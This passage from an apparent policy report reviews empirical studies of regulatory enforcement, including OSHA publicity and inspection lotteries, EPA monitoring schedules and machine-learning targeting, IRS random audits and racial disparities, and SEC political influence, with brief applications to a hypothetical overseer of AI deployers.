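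Johnson argues that employers improved safety because they feared how their workers would react to bad publicity. Violations fell sharply in counties where unions were strong and not at all where they were weak. The two groups of counties probably differ in other ways, such as their industries, so this comparison is less reliable than the one at the threshold. Employers may also have used the releases to learn what OSHA was looking for. The kinds of violation that a release described fell by 0.22 per inspection, and all other kinds combined fell by the same amount. Johnson takes this as evidence against learning, but the publicised kinds were less common to begin with, so they fell by 25% compared with 15% for the rest. The estimates are too imprecise to show whether learning played a part.

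Edwin Foulke, who ran OSHA from 2006 to 2008, told Safety+Health that too many things affect safety for anyone to credit a press release with improving it. But those other things should be about the same on both sides of the threshold, which largely answers his objection. Foulke also complained that an employer with many smaller violations escapes publicity if its fine is low, and this is a fair criticism of the policy. The first Trump administration dropped the policy, although OSHA was still issuing releases that named employers and their fines in early 2026.

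In the 2017 draft, a press release had essentially no effect on workplaces in other sectors, however close they were. This may be the most useful finding for an overseer of AI deployers, as it supports the doubt about whether a hospital would take notice of a bank's fine. The overseer would probably need to penalise and publicise at least one case in each industry.

### How far a regulator's reputation reaches

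In *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance*, Shimshack and Ward (2005) found that one fine cut violations at paper mills across a state by about two-thirds. They compared mills in the year after a fine with the same mills at other times, assuming that nothing else reduced violations in that year.

Regulators may impose fines after an unusually bad spell, in which case some of the drop would have happened anyway. But Shimshack and Ward found that such spells lasted no more than about three months, while the average fine came more than five months after the violation, so this probably explains little of the drop. It is harder to rule out that a new governor or agency head fined a mill and became stricter in other ways at the same time.

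The mills also reported their own discharges. If a fine makes managers more afraid to admit violations, reported pollution will fall even if actual pollution does not. Shimshack and Ward checked whether mills reported more pollution in months when an inspector was present and found no significant difference. But inspectors had to discuss their plans with management beforehand, and the researchers concede that this test would miss a mill that quickly cleaned up for the visit. Employees did have a strong reason to report honestly, because false reporting could lead to prison.

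The result is based on only 24 fines, which 8 of the 23 regulatory authorities imposed. The estimated reduction in the first year ranged from 31% to 75% between states, and the 27% reduction in the second year could be due to chance. The same authorities recorded 423 violations, or about 18 for every fine. Where fines are this rare, managers learn a lot about the regulator from a new one. Another fine from an agency that already imposes them every month would probably have less effect.

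Distance from the regulator may also matter. Kedia and Rajgopal (2011), in *Do the SEC’s Enforcement Preferences Affect Corporate Misconduct?*, studied 331 companies that corrected their accounts between January 1997 and June 2002 because irregularities had inflated their income. Counties within 100 km of SEC headquarters or one of its five regional offices had a smaller share of these companies than of all public companies.

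Kedia and Rajgopal estimate that being near an office reduces the number of restating companies in a county by about 0.1. The 331 restating companies were spread over 985 counties, an average of 0.34 per county, so the reduction is about a third. They state that distant counties were three and a half times as likely to have a restatement, but this appears to be an arithmetical slip, because they compare the 0.1 with 0.028, the share of all companies that restated.

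They offer two explanations, both involving deterrence. Managers near an SEC office may know more about what the agency is investigating, perhaps through lawyers who used to work there. The SEC may also prefer to investigate nearby companies because travel is expensive, and companies may know this. The SEC did bring more enforcement actions close to its offices.

Another possible explanation is that companies near the SEC's offices already differed from those farther away. The SEC had not opened a new office since 1954, so it can't have chosen the locations in response to the accounting scandals of the 1990s. But its offices were in places like New York, Chicago and Los Angeles, where companies may have had more experienced accountants or more demanding investors. The result held when Kedia and Rajgopal controlled for the number of analysts following local companies, institutional shareholders,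 debt and takeovers, but these controls can't account for every difference. Restatements are also an imperfect measure of misconduct, because a well-advised company may learn to inflate its income without breaking the rules.

Counties where the SEC had previously acted against more than two companies also had fewer restatements, while one or two past cases made no clear difference. The remaining companies may have learned from their neighbours' punishment, or there may have been fewer dishonest companies left to restate because the SEC had already caught some. Kedia and Rajgopal acknowledge that they cannot tell these explanations apart.

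A change in enforcement at a fixed location would be a better test, because researchers could compare the same companies before and after it. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *When the SEC Watches More Closely, Do Companies Take Fewer Risks?* (2026) describes a study of one such change. In April 2007 the SEC gave regional status to its six district offices, which had previously reported to regional offices. However, the study examines how much risk companies take, and closer scrutiny could reduce honest risk-taking as well as fraud.

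### Monitoring on a known schedule

Some American air-quality monitors run only one day in six, on a public EPA schedule. *Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) uses satellite data to compare the air on monitored and unmonitored days. The comparison assumes that nothing else affecting pollution follows a six-day cycle. This is very plausible, because factories and traffic follow a seven-day week, and monitoring falls once on each day of the week every 42 days.

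The air was significantly worse on unmonitored days. Zou attributes the difference to short-term cuts in pollution on monitored days, especially when high pollution put a city at risk of breaking the federal standard. Cities also issued more air-quality warnings on monitored days, which suggests local governments helped coordinate the cuts. According to the American Economic Association, the places with the largest gaps tended to have a lot of mining and wood-product manufacturing.

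The EPA Office of Inspector General (2025) examined the same question. According to Oil & Gas Watch's summary, its report cites analyses in which soot was about 9% higher on days when monitors that run every third day were off, and about 4% higher when daily monitors went down. The report warns that pollution may go unreported but does not accuse any particular site of malice.

Daily monitors have no scheduled days off, so the 4% needs another explanation. A wildfire could foul the air and knock out the equipment at the same time. Local officials might also switch monitors off when they expect bad air. *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring* (Mu, Rubin and Zou, 2021) tests for these deliberate shutdowns, using public pollution alerts as a record of what officials expected.

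A published schedule makes detection very likely on one day and almost impossible on the next five. If the EPA instead picked the same number of days at random and kept them secret, a polluter would face a one-in-six chance of being monitored each day. Whether this would reduce pollution depends on the penalty. If a one-in-six chance is too small to deter polluters, they might stop cutting back altogether, as drivers do in Lazear's model when police are few and hidden. Even then, the EPA would measure the year's air more accurately, because its readings would be a fair sample.

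A regulator that announces its tests of AI systems faces the same problem. A bank that knows when inspectors will examine its lending software could have staff review every refusal that week and stop the week after. An AI developer could run stricter filters on its model during the test. Advance notice does less harm when the test concerns something a firm cannot quickly change and then change back, such as the data it used to train a model.

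The overseer could also announce its visit but examine decisions from randomly chosen days in the past. The bank can't retroactively treat last March's applicants better, although it might tamper with the records. To detect this kind of gaming, the overseer would need a source of data that, like Zou's satellite, covers the untested days and is outside the firm's control. Complaints from rejected applicants might work if there were enough of them.

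### Escalating scrutiny of repeat violators

Harrington's model predicts that a regulator can achieve a lot with small fines if it escalates by watching past violators more closely. *Escalation of Scrutiny* (Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer, 2020) estimates how much escalation achieves for the EPA, which designates serious or persistent air polluters as "high priority violators" and treats them more severely.

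An example with invented numbers shows why escalation might help. Suppose 50 plants each violate a rule this year because of a fault that will cause another violation next year unless the plant spends $100,000 on repairs. Inspectors catch every violation, so the repair is worthwhile only if the fine for next year's violation is more than $100,000. If the regulator must charge the same fine for every violation, the plants pay over $5 million in total for this year's violations and then make the repairs. If it can charge nothing for the first violation and just over $100,000 for the second, they make the same repairs and pay no fines.

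The EPA did not switch off its escalation policy, so Blundell and colleagues could not make a before-and-after comparison. Instead, they built a model in which plants decide when to invest in cleaner equipment, estimated each kind of plant's costs from plants' past behavior, and simulated a regulator that ignores a plant's record. Without escalation, pollution damage would be 164% higher for the same amount of fines. Keeping the damage constant would require 519% more in fines, or about six times as much.

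These numbers depend heavily on the model. The data show how plants invest under the EPA's existing policy, but how they would invest under a very different one is the model's prediction. The simulation assumes that managers look ahead and understand how the EPA will treat them after each violation. If many of them think only about the current fine, abolishing escalation would do less harm than the simulation suggests. Cason and Gangadharan's students responded to leverage much more weakly than the theory predicted, which is a reason for caution.

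Blundell and colleagues allow plants to differ in their costs, which partly answers Raymond's objection that Harrington's result relies on identical firms. They also found that the designation is costly to most plants, separately from the fines. The conclusion that escalation helps is therefore fairly credible, but the 164% figure is much less certain than an estimate from a direct comparison like Johnson's or Zou's would be.

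### Cuts in staff

Staff cuts could also supply natural experiments, but the evidence on recent cuts is still mostly about what agencies did. OSHA made 20% fewer inspections between April and September 2025 than in the same months of 2024, and found 42% fewer wilful violations, according to a letter that Mondaq quotes. Wilful violations per inspection fell by about 28%. The figures do not show whether inspectors looked less thoroughly or became more reluctant to call a violation wilful, or whether employers behaved better.

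A study in Occupational Health & Safety (2026) compares OSHA under several presidents and includes preliminary data for 2025. It found less enforcement, fewer staff and fewer complex inspections in Trump's first term than under Bush or Obama, and it cites research that associates these trends with rising workplace deaths. This association is weak evidence of causation, because the number of deaths also depends on how many people work in dangerous industries such as construction. None of these figures measures how much harm the cuts of 2025 and 2026 have done.

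A better study would compare the states under federal OSHA with those that run their own safety programmes. Suppose that after the federal cuts, deaths per million workers rose by 6% in the first group and by 2% in the second. The cuts would account for roughly 4 percentage points of the rise in the first group, provided the death rate would otherwise have changed by the same percentage in both. Deaths would be a better measure than reported injuries, because employers who no longer expect an inspector may report fewer injuries even if more workers get hurt.

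Such a study might find little at first even if the cuts are harmful. The effect of the press releases Johnson studied lasted at least three years, so employers may keep behaving for some time as if OSHA were as active as before. The delay could be even longer at the SEC, because a fraud that examiners would have caught in 2026 may not be discovered until the money runs out.

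## Tests of targeting by prediction

An agency that has lost inspectors may be able to offset some of the loss by choosing more carefully whom to inspect. Several agencies hope to do this with machine learning, which uses patterns in past records to predict which firms are breaking the rules. Researchers have tried such predictions on restaurants, polluters, workplaces and taxpayers. The estimated gains are often large, but many come from simulations. The most reliable estimates come from the EPA and OSHA, where researchers could compare the results of real inspections.

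### How to build a risk score

A risk score estimates how likely a firm is to break a rule, or how much harm it is likely to do. Chicago's health department built one for restaurants and published the data and code, so outsiders could check each step. *Hindsight Analysis of the Chicago Food Inspection Forecasting Model* (Kannan, Shapiro and Bilgic, 2019) was the first such check.

The city's data scientists started with records of 17,075 routine inspections. They set out to predict whether the inspector would cite at least one critical violation, such as food at an unsafe temperature. About 14% of the inspections had led to such a citation. They described each inspection with 16 inputs, including the restaurant's last result, the time since that visit, the day's temperature and the number of burglaries nearby. Six of the inputs recorded which group of inspectors the restaurant's inspector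 belonged to.

The next step was to fit a logistic regression, which gives each input a weight:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = b_0 + b_1x_1 + \dots + b_{16}x_{16}$$

Here $p$ is the chance of a citation, each $x$ is an input and each $b$ is the weight that best fits the past inspections. A critical violation at the last inspection has a weight of 0.427, which multiplies the odds of a citation by $e^{0.427}$, or about 1.5. It would raise a restaurant's predicted chance of a citation from 10% to about 15%.

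The data scientists tested the score on 1,637 later inspections that they had not used to set the weights. If inspectors had visited these restaurants in order of their scores, they would have found critical violations an average of 7.4 days earlier than they did. The first half of the visits would have found 69% of the offending restaurants, compared with about 50% in a random order.

### What the Chicago score picked up

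The inspectors had the largest weights in Chicago's model. The strictest group cited critical violations in 41% of its inspections and the most lenient in about 2%. If a restaurant's predicted chance of a citation was otherwise 10%, an inspector from the strictest group raised it to about 34%, and one from the most lenient group lowered it to about 3%. In the test, the model put all 99 restaurants last inspected by the strictest group among the first 234 visits. Kannan and colleagues objected that a restaurant has no control over who inspects it.

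In *Fair Decision-Making for Food Inspections*, Singh, Shah and colleagues (2021) looked at restaurants that more than one group of inspectors had visited and confirmed that the difference came from the inspectors, not from strict inspectors visiting worse restaurants. Since each inspector works in a limited part of Chicago, the score favoured neighbourhoods with strict inspectors. In two of the city's nine areas, inspectors would have found violations at least 10 days later than the citywide average. Singh and colleagues got fairer schedules by hiding the inspector's group when calculating scores, or by reordering only the visits on each inspector's own list. Both methods worked better than retraining the model.

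The seven-day gain is also doubtful. The simulation assumed that a violation found on one day would have been there on any other day of the two-month test, but Kannan and colleagues found temperature violations were more common in warm weather. After the city began using the score in 2015, citation rates rose in both routine inspections and those prompted by complaints. If inspectors had been catching problems earlier, the complaint inspections should have found fewer violations. City staff thought changes to the inspection programme could explain the rise. So there is no good evidence that the score made Chicago's restaurants safer.

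### Violations recorded only where someone looked

Chicago had records for nearly all its restaurants, because it inspects them all regularly and uses the score only to decide which to inspect first. Most agencies have inspection results for only a small and unusual minority of firms.

Suppose an agency oversees 1,000 chemical plants and 1,000 laundries, and has inspected 200 of the plants and 10 of the laundries. If the software treats uninspected firms as compliant, it will score laundries as very unlikely to break the rules. If it ignores uninspected firms, it has data on only 10 laundries. Those 10 may also be unrepresentative, because an inspector may have visited them after smelling solvent in the street, a reason nobody recorded. The score could then overstate the risk from laundries. Either error may persist after the next round of inspections. If the score understates the risk from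 laundries, inspectors will stay away from them, and the agency will collect more data only on chemical plants.

The problem affects estimates of how much a score would help. Stanford News' *Stanford students deploy machine learning to aid environmental monitoring* (2018) describes a study by Hino, Benami and Brooks of more than 300,000 facilities regulated under the Clean Water Act. The EPA and the states can inspect fewer than 10% of these facilities a year. The researchers used past inspections to predict which facilities would fail an inspection, then scored them all, including those that nobody had inspected.

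Inspecting by score would find up to seven times as many violations as current practice if inspectors could move freely between states and ignore facilities with low scores. When the researchers kept each state's inspection budget separate and gave every facility some minimum chance of a visit, it found about twice as many as current practice. Doubling would still be very useful, but both figures depend on the score being right about facilities with no inspection results to check it against.

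The EPA did check a similar prediction for hazardous waste. *Can Machine Learning Improve the Environment?* reports that inspection data covered about 2% of sites. From that data, the researchers estimated that their model would raise the hit rate, the share of inspections that find a severe violation, by 46%. They then ran a national field test in which, according to Bay Area Science, the EPA and the model each chose half of the facilities to inspect. The model's choices had a hit rate 79% higher than the agency's. At that rate, the EPA could find the same number of severe violators with about 44% fewer inspections.

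This is probably the best evidence that prediction can beat officials' judgement, because inspectors visited both the sites the model picked and the sites officials picked. *Increasing Inspection Efficiency using Machine Learning*, from the University of Chicago Energy & Environment Lab, reports that earlier estimates had not convinced EPA staff, and that the agency decided to use the model nationwide after the test. A higher hit rate does not show that pollution fell, and it does not make up for sites that go uninspected. Borst (2026), in *Watchdog*, reports that a fifth of large hazardous waste generators went without an inspection between 2020 and 2024.

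A good score also helps only if inspectors use it. The researchers have since built a model for air pollution. J-PAL's *The Robot Made Me Do It* describes a proposed trial that would give inspectors access to the model's predictions in stages, to test whether they act on them.

### OSHA's lottery among dangerous workplaces

*Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) had two advantages over most studies of targeting. Employers report injuries to OSHA whether or not it inspects them, so the data also covered workplaces it had not inspected. OSHA had also chosen many of its targets by lottery.

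The study covers an earlier version of Site-Specific Targeting, using OSHA's lists from 2001 to 2010. Each year OSHA put the roughly 3,500 workplaces with the highest reported injury rates on a primary list and the next 7,000 on a secondary list. If an area office could not inspect every workplace on its list, it entered the number it could inspect, and software picked that many at random. The researchers compared two groups of cases, 6,977 in which the software picked the workplace and 9,164 in which it did not.

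Over five years, workplaces that the lottery picked had about 3.5% fewer serious injuries, meaning injuries that kept someone off work, than workplaces it didn't pick. This understates the effect of an inspection, because by the end of the period OSHA had inspected only 78% of the workplaces picked and had also inspected 28% of the others. Adjusting for this, Johnson and colleagues estimated that each inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries over five years, a reduction of 9%.

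The size of the effect is uncertain, with a margin of error around the 3.5% that runs from just above zero to about 7%. An earlier analysis put the effect at only 0.8 injuries per inspection, but it covered four years and did not adjust for later inspections in the comparison group. Arnold Ventures, which funded the research, considered that analysis "highly suggestive but not yet strong evidence". However, the 9% matches the result of the smaller Californian trial, which makes it more believable.

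Conversable Economist's *Improving Regulatory Targeting* (2024) quotes the researchers' estimate that an inspection was worth about $125,000 to society, or 35 times what it cost OSHA. This comparison leaves out whatever employers spent to make their workplaces safer.

### Expected harm and expected effect

An inspector can prevent more injuries by choosing workplaces by the expected effect of a visit than by expected harm. Suppose a foundry will have 40 injuries next year without a visit, and a furniture factory will have 15. The foundry already employs safety specialists, so a visit would prevent only 2% of its injuries, or 0.8. A visit to the factory would prevent 20%, or 3. Targeting by expected harm would send the inspector to the foundry, even though visiting the factory would prevent more injuries.

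The expected effect of an inspection is much harder to predict, because nobody can observe the same workplace both with and without one. OSHA's lottery made an estimate possible. Johnson and colleagues repeatedly split the workplaces into random halves. In one half, they trained one model to predict injuries at uninspected workplaces and another to find the kinds of workplace where inspections seemed to prevent the most injuries. They then used the models to rank the workplaces in the other half, and used the lottery to measure how much inspections had helped those at the top. The inputs included past injuries, industry, hours worked, earlier complaints and how promptly the company paid its bills.

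They estimated how many injuries OSHA would have prevented with the same number of inspections under different rules:

| Whom OSHA inspects | Injuries prevented, compared with the actual programme |
|---|---|
| Workplaces with the most injuries over the past four years | 1.9 times |
| Workplaces with the most predicted injuries | 2.1 times |
| Workplaces where a visit has the largest estimated effect | 2.2 times |

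*Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2024) puts the potential gain at up to 16,000 fewer injured workers over the decade.

A simple four-year count would have raised the total from 1 to 1.9, and the best model would have raised it to 2.2, so three-quarters of the improvement requires no machine learning. According to Conversable Economist, the simple count works because it smooths out the bad luck that can put a normally safe workplace on OSHA's list.

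The size of the workplaces probably matters too. OSHA ranked them by injuries per worker, while the alternatives use the total number of injuries. A warehouse with 1,000 workers and 5 injuries per 100 has 50 injuries a year, while a workshop with 50 workers and 12 per 100 has 6. If a visit prevents 9% of injuries at each, it prevents 4.5 at the warehouse and about 0.5 at the workshop, yet OSHA's ranking would put the workshop first. But a large warehouse presumably takes longer to inspect, so the gain per hour of an inspector's time may be smaller than the table suggests.

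Targeting visits by their predicted effect worked barely better than targeting them by predicted injuries. When Johnson and colleagues considered only the lists from 2007 to 2010, targeting by predicted injuries did at least as well. An agency that has not assigned visits by lottery would therefore lose little by targeting predicted harm, provided that visits prevent the most harm in the places where the most harm is expected. This was not true of the extra inspections in Gujarat, where plants slightly over the legal limit had little reason to respond.

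The estimates also assume that a new rule would not change how uninspected employers behave. To test this, the researchers compared workplaces on either side of the cutoff for OSHA's lists. Those just above it were about 30 percentage points more likely to be inspected. Yet among workplaces not selected by the lottery, those above the cutoff had no fewer injuries afterwards than those below. This supports the assumption, but it shows no sign of general deterrence. OSHA did not tell employers that they were on a list until an inspector arrived, so managers could not easily respond to the higher risk.

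### The FDA's use of AI

In June 2025 the FDA launched Elsa, an AI assistant designed to help with reading, writing and summarising. Elsa runs on a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots. The FDA announced that staff were already using it to "identify high-priority inspection targets", but published no results of that use.

In May 2026 the FDA announced a pilot of one-day inspections at lower-risk sites. According to *One Day at a Time* (Richardson and Snow, 2026), the FDA uses AI to identify these sites but has not published which tool it uses, what data go into the risk score or what the cutoff is for low risk. It has not said clearly whether its AI tool Elsa is involved. By late April the FDA had completed about 46 of these inspections, most of which led to no action. When it announced the pilot, it was still working out how to evaluate it.

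The clean results are weak evidence that the score is accurate, because a one-day inspection may miss problems. If one in ten of these sites had a serious fault and a short visit caught half of these faults, 46 visits would uncover only about two. The measures the FDA planned to use, such as how often investigators extended a visit, would not reveal the faults that investigators missed. To find those, the agency could fully inspect a random sample of the sites that the AI had rated low-risk.

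### Why some inspections should stay random

*Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022) explains that the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) already picks about 15,000 tax returns a year by a form of random sampling and checks them almost line by line. The IRS uses the results to estimate how much tax people fail to report and to train the score that it uses to choose its ordinary audits. The ordinary audits do not feed back into the score, so it does not learn only from suspicious returns. The disadvantage is that many random audits fall on people who have done nothing wrong.

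Henderson and colleagues tested whether one set of audits could both collect money and measure misreporting. Using nine years of the random audits, they simulated an agency that could check 600 returns a year:

| How the agency picks returns | Unreported tax found | Average error in estimated misreporting | Spread of the estimates | Audits that found almost nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at random | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53% |
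| All by highest score | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 8.8% | 37% |
| 10% at random, the rest by score | $41.3 million | 6.1% | 7.5% | 38% |
| By lot, with better odds for higher scores | $41.5 million | 0.4% | 31.0% | 38% |

Making a tenth of the audits random reduced the average error by more than 60% and lowered revenue by about 5%, a drop small enough to be due to chance. The last method nearly eliminated the average error, but its estimates varied widely, so any single one could be far off.

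An example with 100 inspections shows why. Suppose a score divides 10,000 firms into 1,000 with high scores, of which 40% are violating, and 9,000 with low scores, of which 5% are. An agency that makes all 100 inspections in the first group finds 40 violators but learns nothing about the second. If it instead makes 80 inspections in the first group and 20 in the second, picking by lot within each, it can expect these results:

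| | High scores | Low scores | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 |
| Inspections | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Violators found | 32 | 1 | 33 |
| Firms that each inspection represents | 12.5 | 450 | |
| Estimated violators | 400 | 450 | 850 |

The agency finds seven fewer violators but gets an estimate for all 10,000 firms that is right on average. The estimate depends heavily on the 20 visits to low-scoring firms. There is a 36% chance that inspectors find no violators on those visits, which would lower the estimate to 400. If they find two, it rises to 1,300. The agency would have to combine several years of results to get a reliable figure. The estimate also omits any violations that inspectors miss.

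Random visits can also correct the score. Suppose 900 of the low-scoring firms use a new process that the old records do not cover, and 30% of them are violating. An agency that inspects only high-scoring firms will never find out. An agency that also makes 20 random visits a year to low-scoring firms will reach about ten firms using the new process in five years and find about three violators, which should be enough to make it look more closely.

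Random visits also mean that no firm is completely safe from inspection, but they probably deter little. Each low-scoring firm in the example can expect a visit once every 450 years, so under Becker's condition the penalty would have to be more than 450 times the gain. Twenty random inspections a year are enough to start measuring these firms, but deterring them would take many more.

A new overseer of AI deployers would have no past inspections to build a score from. If it made 190 inspections in its first year and 20% of deployers were violating, it would have at most 38 violations to learn from, while Chicago's training data included about 2,400 inspections that found a critical violation. The overseer would do better to pick its first targets at random, as Norway did with importers. That would measure the violation rate to within about six percentage points and provide a representative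 sample for building later scores.

### Firms that alter the data

A firm that knows what goes into its score may try to lower it. An employer can lower an injury-based score by guarding a machine, as the regulator wants, or by discouraging workers from reporting injuries, which makes the score less accurate and the workplace no safer. Hino and colleagues warned that polluters might manipulate the data they report, and that those who know they have a low score might relax their standards.

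Johnson and colleagues checked OSHA's data for signs that employers had adjusted their reports to stay off the lists. Such adjustments would have left an unusual number of employers with injury rates just below the cutoff, but the data showed no bunching there. Aiming for the cutoff would have been hard because it usually changed from year to year and applied to injuries from two years earlier. OSHA also checked a random sample of reports against employers' own logs and could impose large fines for inaccurate reports.

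The absence of bunching does not show that the reports were accurate, because employers who hide half of their injuries without knowing the cutoff would not cluster just below it. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Updating OSHA Inspection Policies* argues that targeting by injury rate alone sends inspectors to many compliant firms while missing dangerous ones that report inaccurately.

Information is harder for a firm to alter when it comes from someone else. Danish taxpayers rarely hid income that their employers had already reported, and a workplace score could similarly use hospital records or insurance claims. Software can also look for inconsistent reports. England's Environment Agency is introducing automated checks for anomalies in waste companies' returns, according to Envirotec's *Environment Agency to deploy AI to target waste crime and non-compliance* (2026).

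Keeping the score secret makes gaming harder, but it also prevents outsiders from finding mistakes. Nobody outside the FDA can check its score as Kannan and colleagues checked Chicago's. As a compromise, Chicago published the model and the training data but withheld inspection dates and inspectors' identities. This let researchers discover how much the score depended on inspectors without letting restaurants know when to expect an inspection.

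The overseer of AI deployers would be especially easy to game if it scored firms on their own descriptions of their systems. A bank could lower its score by claiming that its lending software only advises staff, who make the final decision. The overseer could test that claim by asking for a random sample of loan decisions and counting how often staff overruled the software.

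## Studies of bias and political influence in the choice of targets

To tell favouritism from ordinary rationing, researchers need to know how an impartial agency would have chosen its targets, and they seldom have the data. The best evidence comes from American tax audits, because the IRS checks some returns at random, which provides a benchmark. Studies of political influence on the SEC lack such a benchmark, as does anyone trying to judge the US government's decision in June 2026 to make Anthropic, a frontier developer, withdraw two AI models.

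### Why bias and triage look alike

Suppose that each year a regulator punishes 2% of the firms that donate to politicians and 4% of those that do not. If 10% of firms in each group break the rules, the regulator punishes 20% of the violators among donors and 40% of the others, which looks like favouritism. But if only 5% of donors break the rules, it punishes 40% of violators in both groups. Its records would be the same in both cases, because they leave out the violators it never found.

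Some researchers look for bias by comparing how often inspections of different groups find violations. If officials inspect political donors only when the evidence is overwhelming, those inspections should find violations unusually often. But an impartial agency can produce the same pattern. Suppose an agency inspects every firm that seems at least 20% likely to be violating the rules, and that the restaurants above this threshold are all 25% likely and the builders all 60% likely. Inspectors will find violations at 25% of the restaurants and 60% of the builders they visit, although the agency applied the same threshold to both.

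Random inspections avoid both problems because they include firms that the agency would normally ignore. Even when they confirm a gap between groups, hostile officials may not be the cause.

### Race and American tax audits

*Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024) examined about 148 million tax returns for 2014 and the 780,000 audits that followed. The IRS does not record race, so the researchers estimated each taxpayer's probability of being Black from their name and neighbourhood. Because these estimates contain errors, the researchers calculated the racial gap in audit rates in two ways, designed to give a lower and an upper limit, and checked their assumptions against North Carolina records of self-reported race. They found that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers.

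Most of the gap was among people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit, a payment to low-income workers through the tax system. The IRS audited about 3.00% of Black claimants and 1.04% of other claimants. Hostile officials are unlikely to explain this gap, because software selects the vast majority of these returns and does not use race. Black claimants' tendency to underreport more tax does not explain it either, because the IRS still audited them more often than other claimants who had underreported similar amounts. The IRS's random audits made this comparison possible.

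The explanation lies mainly in what the software was looking for. A claimant can underpay by claiming too much credit, for example by listing a child who does not qualify, or by hiding business income. The IRS's main programme for selecting these audits looks for overclaimed credits. Elzayn and colleagues used the random audits to simulate programmes with different aims, each auditing the same share of claimants:

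| What the programme looks for | Black claimants audited | Other claimants audited |
|---|---|---|
| Actual IRS audits | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| Overclaimed credits, as predicted by software | 2.84% | 1.09% |
| Overclaimed credits, if the IRS knew the true amounts | 2.31% | 1.23% |
| All underreported tax, as predicted by software | 0.45% | 1.71% |
| All underreported tax, if the IRS knew the true amounts | 0.74% | 1.63% |

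In the simulations, selecting returns for all underreported tax, not just overclaimed credits, reverses the gap. Auditors found wrongly claimed dependants on about 27% of Black claimants' returns and 16% of other claimants' returns, perhaps partly because a person who lives with an unmarried partner cannot claim the partner's child, even if they help to support the child. But the people who hid the most business income were disproportionately not Black. The simulations are approximate because the IRS keeps its selection method secret, but the one that selects returns by predicted overclaimed credits comes very close to the actual audit rates.

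Prediction errors seem to have widened the gap. If the IRS had known exactly who was overclaiming credits, the gap would have been about 1.1 percentage points, compared with about 1.75 when the IRS relied on software predictions. One possible reason is that the IRS uses birth certificates to check who can claim a child, and the certificates of children claimed by Black taxpayers are more likely to lack the father's name.

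Cost could justify concentrating audits on credits. An audit of a claimant with substantial business income costs the IRS about $370, compared with $23 for other claimants. If the IRS looked for all underreported tax instead, the share of audits aimed at claimants with substantial business income would rise from 3% to 93%, and the average cost of an audit from about $33 to $345. Each audit would also uncover about $4,200 more tax, far more than the added cost. On a fixed budget, however, the IRS could do only a tenth as many audits and would probably find less tax in total.

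An agency short of skilled staff can shift towards auditing the poor without anyone intending it. *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity* (2022) reports that between 2010 and 2019 the IRS lost 25–40% of the examiners who conduct in-person audits, which it uses more for people with higher incomes. Cheap audits by post can also look more productive than they are, because the IRS generally disallows the credit if a claimant does not reply. Elzayn and colleagues point out that a missing reply does not prove the claim was wrong.

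### Political connections and the SEC

*Political connections and SEC enforcement* (Correia, 2014) found that companies with long-term political connections, through campaign contributions and lobbying, were less likely to face SEC enforcement and got lower penalties when they did. Contributions to politicians who were well placed to put pressure on the SEC made more difference than other contributions. This is the most suggestive result, because if donors were just more honest than other companies, the choice of recipient should not matter much. But companies choose which politicians to support, and those that support the SEC's overseers in Congress may also hire the best securities lawyers, who could keep them out of trouble by legitimate means.

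Heese, Khan and Ramanna (2017), in *Is the SEC captured?*, studied an earlier stage of oversight, when SEC staff review a company's filings and send comment letters with questions about them. Politically connected companies got more of these reviews than other companies, and their reviews covered more issues and involved more senior staff. They should have got fewer if connections protected companies at every stage. Heese and colleagues concluded that the results were inconsistent with capture, in which a regulator serves the companies it is supposed to control.

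That conclusion may go too far, because both studies can be right. Staff write the comment letters, but the SEC's politically appointed commissioners vote on enforcement actions, so political pressure could reduce penalties without affecting reviews. There is also an innocent explanation. If staff question connected companies more closely, those companies may correct their accounts before a mistake turns into an enforcement case. The study of comment letters makes it unlikely that connected companies escape the SEC's attention altogether, but it cannot show whether the SEC is lenient once it finds something serious.

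*Government Preferences and SEC Enforcement* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2015) sets out Heese's argument that politicians may influence the SEC on behalf of voters, whatever a company's connections. For instance, a senator might ask the SEC to go easy on a large local employer that had never donated to the senator. Whether that is improper is partly a political question, but it still weakens deterrence at large employers.

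### What the law allows

American courts rarely overrule an agency's decision not to take enforcement action. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), prisoners on death row asked the FDA to act against the use of drugs for lethal injections, a use it had not approved. The FDA refused. The Supreme Court held that courts generally cannot review such refusals, because an agency must weigh its resources and priorities and is better placed than a judge to do so. Congress can limit this freedom by specifying in a statute when the agency must act.

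*United States v. Texas* (2023) created another obstacle. Texas and Louisiana challenged federal guidelines that prioritized arresting some groups of immigrants over others. The Supreme Court held that the states had no standing to sue, so it did not decide whether the guidelines were lawful. A company that believed an agency was protecting its competitor would probably face both obstacles.

A person whom the government has singled out can usually challenge the decision in court, but proving bias is very hard. In *United States v. Armstrong* (1996), Black defendants charged with crack cocaine offences showed that all 24 such cases closed by the local federal public defender's office in 1991 had involved Black defendants, and asked for the prosecutors' files to look for evidence of bias. The Supreme Court refused because they had not shown that prosecutors spared similar suspects of other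 races. Much of the evidence needed to show this is likely to be in the government's files, so defendants may be unable to establish a right to see the files without already having them.

To win such a case, a defendant must also prove a discriminatory purpose. A challenge to the IRS's audits would probably fail on this point despite the large gap, because the software did not use race and the agency had other reasons for choosing whom to audit.

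EU law is formally more demanding. The Charter of Fundamental Rights obliges the European Commission, which includes the AI Office, to act impartially and give reasons for its decisions. The EU's courts also require it to treat comparable cases alike unless it has an objective reason not to. But a company that has broken the rules generally cannot escape a fine by showing that the Commission spared another violator.

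### The withdrawal of two AI models in June 2026

On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop giving foreign nationals access to its most powerful models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Fable was a version of Mythos for general use, with more safeguards. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's employees. Anthropic shut off both models for everyone because it could not reliably sort its users by nationality, as Rozenshtein explained in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026).

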